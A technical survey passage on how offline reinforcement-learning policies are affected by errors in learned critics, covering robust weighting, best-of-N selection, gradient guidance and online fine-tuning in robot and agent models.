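*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) keeps the weights and changes how the policy fits the actions. A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread minimises a weighted squared distance to the recorded actions, so a distant bad action can strongly affect the policy even if its weight is small. Hu replaces the squared distance with functions that grow more slowly, such as the absolute distance. In a test on Hopper data with fixed advantage estimates, the score rose from 59 with the squared distance to 76 with a function that gives distant actions almost no influence.

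These functions depend on distance and don't measure critic error. Suppose nine recorded actions lie at 0, each with a weight of 1, and the critic overrates a tenth action at 1. If the tenth action has a weight of 5, the squared distance puts the policy at 0.36 and the absolute distance leaves it at 0. If the weight is 20, the squared distance puts the policy at 0.69 and the absolute distance moves it to 1. The robust version therefore keeps moderate overrating from moving the policy, but once the overrated action has more than half the total weight, the policy moves all the way to that action.

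Hu's full method also draws actions with high estimated advantages more often during training. This appears to matter more than changing the distance. On HalfCheetah data from mixed policies, it raised the score from 63 to 93 even with the ordinary squared distance. Yet the method still applies the exponential weight to the actions it draws. If it draws them in proportion to the same exponential, the estimated advantage and its errors count twice, which has the same effect as halving the temperature before any cap. Hu reports the best score reached at any point in training, so the results would not reveal a policy that improved and later got worse by exploiting its critic.

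## What happens when the policy or critic meets new situations after training

Kostrikov and colleagues say only that IQL, which learns in-sample, avoids evaluating unseen actions during training. After deployment, however, the policy has to act in every state it encounters, including states missing from the log. The network always outputs some action, which may be one that was never recorded and that the critic never learned to rate.

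Suppose the bug-repair policy has learned to open the source after almost every failed test. It will then reach many states that the log hardly covers, such as one with the source code of an unfamiliar library on screen. Its next command depends on which recorded states the network treats as similar, and may be a bad one. This is a failure of generalisation, not critic exploitation, because the command wasn't selected for its high rating. The same mistake could happen with a perfect critic. Exploitation can occur after training only if the developer uses the critic's ratings again to choose actions.

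### Policy errors in states outside the data

Park and colleagues tried to measure how much this kind of generalisation matters. They measured a policy's error, meaning how far its actions differed from an expert's, in three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states that the policy visited when it ran. They then continued training IQL policies online on two ant mazes, a kitchen task and three robot-hand tasks. In many of these tasks, only the error in visited states fell, and the other two often did not change at all. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of the policy's score.

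Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible on the states that the data cover, and that performance depends mainly on what the policy does elsewhere. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The error on recorded states stayed flat during online training, which shows that the training didn't help there, but that error could still be large. The visited states also change as the policy improves, so some of the fall in error on them may come from reaching easier states. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that distance from one expert is a poor measure when several different actions work equally well.

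In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained plain imitation policies, which have no critic, on a large ant maze using two encodings of the robot's position. The encodings contained the same information, and the two policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states. Yet one policy performed much better, and the two differed in their errors on the states they visited. Critic exploitation can't explain this gap, so a low score after deployment is weak evidence that a policy has exploited its critic.

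The obvious remedy is to train on data that cover more states. When Park and colleagues added more noise to the expert that collected the data, IQL generally did better, even though the recorded actions were worse. They recommend collecting high-coverage data, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit.

Another remedy is to retrain the policy briefly while it runs. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that must reach a given goal. The method searches the original dataset for stretches of behaviour that start near the current state. It scores each stretch by its recorded rewards plus the critic's value for its last state, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones. After a fixed number of steps, it restores the original weights and repeats the process. This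 improved several standard methods, including a version of IQL, more than using larger networks did with a similar amount of computation.

A policy trained with weighted imitation learns only from recorded actions. The critic can still do harm, because training gives more weight to stretches of data that end in states the critic overrates, and the critic may never have seen those states paired with the current goal. Bagatella and colleagues also tested a version without a critic, which still performed well on expert data.

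### Choosing the best of several actions

Many developers use the critic directly when the policy runs, commonly through best-of-N sampling, where the critic rates N actions sampled from the policy. Few of these actions exactly match recorded ones.

The selection pressure grows slowly with N. If the ratings are normally distributed, the highest of N averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for N = 4, 1.42 for N = 8 and 1.77 for N = 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general limit, √(2 log N). With independent normal errors, as in regressional Goodhart, a larger N never makes the result worse on average.

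An experiment with robots shows how badly this can fail. It used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, trained critics on rollouts of these models with SARSA targets, which use only recorded next actions. Each critic was an ensemble of ten Q-functions, and it rated a chunk by the mean of their values minus half the standard deviation. The table gives success rates in simulation for a model called MolmoAct2. The last column shows how far the chosen chunk's rating exceeded the candidates' average.

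| Task group | No selection | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Apparent advantage at N = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.22, 0.34, 0.45 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.25, 0.36, 0.44 |
| Long tasks | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.11, 0.14, 0.17 |

The ratings rose with N while success fell sharply, which is clear evidence of critic exploitation. This happened even though the critic had trained only on recorded actions and its ratings included a penalty for disagreement. Success also fell in unaltered scenes, from 97.2% to 8.2% with four candidates, so unfamiliar scenes were not the main cause. Kim and colleagues checked that they had used the right critic, ranked the candidates in the right direction and sampled them independently.

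The drop was too large to come from errors that were independent of the candidates' true values. With independent errors, the highest-rated of four candidates would be at least as good on average as one chosen at random. The critic must therefore have tended to overrate bad candidates. Kim and colleagues think that choosing the highest-rated candidate favoured unusual actions, which the limited rollout data didn't cover.

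The same method did little harm to two other models. With one N chosen for each group of tasks, it changed SmolVLA's success rate by between −0.4 and +1.4 percentage points on four groups, and raised π0.5's from 44.0% to 45.6%. It isn't clear why MolmoAct2 was so much more vulnerable.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had much better results with best-of-N in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They also fitted their critic to recorded actions, but pooled data from many tasks and collected new episodes in every round of training. With enough variety in the training tasks, best-of-N improved performance even on tasks the robot had not practised. A method that trained the policy towards highly rated actions did better still.

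New episodes could plausibly explain the difference, because a bad candidate that ranks first in one round can fail on the robot and get a lower rating in the next. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and critics, so the comparison can't show that the new episodes were the cause.

#### Limiting the choice

*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) points out that the risk is greater for chunks, since a sampled sequence of several movements almost never matches a recorded one. Its remedy is to discard suspiciously high ratings before taking the maximum. If P₂₅ and P₇₅ are the lower and upper quartiles of the N ratings, the method discards every candidate rated above

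$$F=P_{75}+0.5\,(P_{75}-P_{25})$$

Suppose eight candidates have ratings of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.95. The limit is about 0.64, so the method rejects the last candidate and takes the one rated 0.62. It makes the same choice whether the 0.95 rating is an error or the candidate really is that good. It also fails if the critic overrates many of the candidates by a similar amount.

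If ratings are normally distributed, the rule's limit lies about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and at least one of 16 candidates exceeds it roughly three times in four. The method therefore often rejects the top candidate even when the critic is accurate, but in return the selection pressure stops growing once N is large.

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the rating of uncertain candidates, and proves that a suitable penalty can beat ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model with normally distributed answers. The penalty has to reflect where the critic is wrong, and the disagreement penalty that Kim and colleagues used evidently didn't track the critic's errors well enough on MolmoAct2.

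FOCAL, the method from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, samples candidate actions from a narrower range when its safety critic estimates that a violation is near, so unusual actions appear less often. This works only if the safety critic detects the danger, which is hardest in an unfamiliar state.

Developers can also train the critic with IQL. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) does this for a robot model, with an expectile of 0.7. Its developers did not collect new data after improving the policy, so the critic had to rate chunks from a policy that differed from the one in its data. They chose an IQL-style critic because they expected its values to be conservative and close to the data. That expectation is reasonable for recorded chunks, but IQL's losses have no term that lowers the ratings of unseen ones.

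### Moving an action along the critic's gradient

Best-of-N can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. The shift along the critic's gradient that Park and colleagues add after training can leave that set:

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where η is the step size. A larger step raises the predicted gain, but also takes the action further from where the critic had data.

Suppose an action is a single number. The critic estimates that increasing it by x raises the return by x, while the true gain is 0.5x − 0.5x². The critic gets the initial direction right but overstates the slope and misses the curvature. A step of 0.5 raises the return by 0.125, although the critic predicts 0.5. A step of 1 gains nothing, and a step of 2 loses 1 while the critic predicts a gain of 2. Small steps can therefore help even with a fairly inaccurate critic, as long as its slope points roughly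 the right way.

In many of the eight tasks that Park and colleagues tested, gradient steps beat both best-of-16 sampling and plain IQL, often by a wide margin. They tuned the step size separately for each kind of task, and the values ranged from 0.0003 for the kitchen task to 1 for exploratory walking data. Part of this range reflects differences in the scale of rewards and actions between tasks. Even so, a developer who can't test the policy has little guidance on when a step becomes too large.

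Another experiment updated the policy's weights while it ran, using the critic's ratings in the states it visited and a penalty for departing from the original policy, and gave similar improvements. The method uses new states but doesn't learn from the rewards there, because the critic stays fixed. If the critic overrates an action, further updates can push the policy towards that action without correcting the rating.

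#### Gradient guidance in robot models

Kim and colleagues used gradients to guide robot models that turn random noise into an action in a series of small steps. An existing approach, QGF, computes the critic's gradient at every step. Their method, AGF, trains a small network in advance to predict how a change at each step will affect the final action's rating, so the robot can run without the critic. Training that network still requires the critic's gradient at generated actions, so errors in the gradient can pass into the network's guidance.

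The table shows SmolVLA's success rates when Kim and colleagues chose the guidance strength on all but one task in a group and tested it on the remaining task.

| Task group | No guidance | QGF | AGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Object | 89.6% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Spatial | 71.6% | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Long tasks | 33.6% | 31.8% | 33.6% |

Guidance usually helped, but QGF did slightly worse than no guidance on two groups. When Kim and colleagues varied the guidance strength from 0.25 to 4, AGF improved the average success rate at every setting, while QGF's gains fluctuated. On a real robot arm, using the strengths from simulation, the success rate over 75 trials was 66.7% without guidance, 68.0% with QGF and 84.0% with AGF.

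Gradient guidance didn't collapse on MolmoAct2, where best-of-N had failed. Success on the goal tasks was 75.4% without guidance, 76.0% with QGF, 76.4% with AGF and 10.4% with best-of-four. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gradient methods making only local corrections to the original policy's action. A critic can evidently be useful for small corrections even when it is very bad at ranking separate samples.

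### Fine-tuning on new experience

Online fine-tuning adds every action that the robot or agent tries to the data, so even an in-sample critic can train on it.

The correction is faster for overrated actions than for underrated ones. In the earlier example of the failed test, a critic that overrated rerunning the test by 0.6 led the policy to rerun it in 78% of cases, and each rerun would provide evidence about the mistaken rating. When the critic instead underrated opening the source by 0.4, the policy opened it in only 12% of cases, so gathering the same amount of evidence would take more than six times as many visits to that state.

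Fresh data also help correct values inflated by a lucky outcome. If the log contains one successful try of an action that succeeds 30% of the time, a critic that memorises it gives the action a value of 1. If 6 of the next 20 tries succeed, the average falls to 7/21, or 0.33. But the agent has to take the bad action to learn this, which may be unacceptable if the action deletes someone's work. The next policy may also favour another overrated action, so correction can take several rounds.

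Kostrikov and colleagues compared three methods on nine tasks, training each method offline and then online for a million steps. The table gives total scores before and after online training.

| Method | Six ant mazes | Three robot-hand tasks | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 107.7 → 108.3 | 46.7 → 103.1 | 154.4 → 211.4 |
| CQL | 151.5 → 231.1 | 31.5 → 9.9 | 182.8 → 241.0 |
| IQL | 370.1 → 473.7 | 38.1 → 124.0 | 408.2 → 597.7 |

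IQL gained 189.5 points and AWAC 57.0. Much of this difference arose because AWAC scored at most 1 on the four larger mazes after offline training. It almost never reached the goal, so its new data contained almost no successes to learn from. On the robot-hand tasks, where IQL started slightly lower than AWAC, the gap was smaller: IQL gained 85.9 points and AWAC 56.4. CQL's score fell on these tasks, which shows that new data don't guarantee improvement.

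These scores are good evidence that IQL suits fine-tuning, but they don't show how much of the gain came from correcting the critic. The policy also learned what to do in the states it reached, which was the main change that Park and colleagues measured during online training. Separating the two effects would require comparing the critic's ratings with true returns before and after fine-tuning.

### Critics for language-model agents

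A language-model agent's commands have no useful gradient, so developers usually rank whole actions. *Digi-Q* (2025) trains a Q-function as the critic for agents that operate Android devices. The agent proposes several actions, the critic ranks them, and the agent learns to produce the one ranked highest. This applies best-of-N selection during training, so the policy can learn the critic's mistakes about the sampled actions.

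DigiRL, an earlier method for the same kind of agent, avoids this in the same way as the original AWR. Its critic estimates only the value of a state, and the method computes advantages from recorded returns for actions the agent has taken. *Digi-Q* reports that training with value functions helps the agent combine useful parts of mediocre runs. It compares how well the agents perform, which doesn't show how often the critic overrated the top-ranked command.

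Collecting more runs doesn't correct a critic's ranking of actions if the critic scores them all with the same bias. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) analyses critics for language agents on long tasks. If each rating can be wrong by up to B, the critic can reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by less than 2B. In the bug-repair log, opening the source is worth 0.3 more than editing at once. A critic that underrates opening the source by 0.16 and overrates editing at once by 0.16 ranks editing higher, even though it is the worse action.

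The paper's method, SCALE, adds a separate signal for whether the run succeeds. This makes good and bad actions easier to tell apart if the success signal has smaller errors and varies less than the return. The formal result covers a simplified selection procedure that SCALE does not use, so it is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee that it works.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

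The company Physical Intelligence uses a critic more cautiously. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. The critic estimates only the value of a state. It learns from the recorded outcome of each attempt, with a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty for failure, so its estimate roughly reflects the time left until success.

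RECAP estimates the advantage of a recorded action from the next 50 steps of the run and the critic's value at the end of them. It labels the action positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and gives the policy this label as an extra input instead of using an exponential weight. It always labels human corrections positive. After training, the developer sets the label to positive. The critic rates only recorded data, and the deployed robot doesn't use it.

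The label also limits how much an overrated action can gain. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for a positive label is

$$\pi(a|s,\text{positive})=\mu(a|s)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}|s,a)}{P(\text{positive}|s)}$$

The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1, so in a state where 40% of the recorded actions have a positive label, no action's probability can rise more than 2.5-fold, however large the critic's error. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data was positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used 10%, which allows a tenfold rise in a typical state.

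The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Each later round added only 300 attempts for folding T-shirts and shorts, and 600 attempts without help plus 360 with human corrections for assembling boxes. Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second.

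Amin and colleagues also trained a policy with AWR on the same data for the laundry task. It succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the RECAP policy. They argue that weighting discards or nearly ignores much of the data, whereas RECAP also trains on the bad actions and labels them as bad. The comparison doesn't show that AWR suffered more from critic errors.

In each round they retrained both the policy and the critic from the original pre-trained versions, which they found helped avoid drift. This may also keep the critic from inheriting the previous round's mistakes, although they didn't test that explanation. They can strengthen the effect of the positive label when the robot runs, but strong settings pushed actions to the edge of the learned range and made the motions too aggressive, which could happen even with correct labels.

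Amin and colleagues show examples in which the value estimate falls when the robot makes a mistake, but they don't measure critic exploitation or test whether the critic overrated the actions that training made more likely. Their results show that a learned critic can help train a useful robot when the critic rates only recorded behaviour and regularly receives new outcomes, but not how much better the robot would have been with an exact critic.
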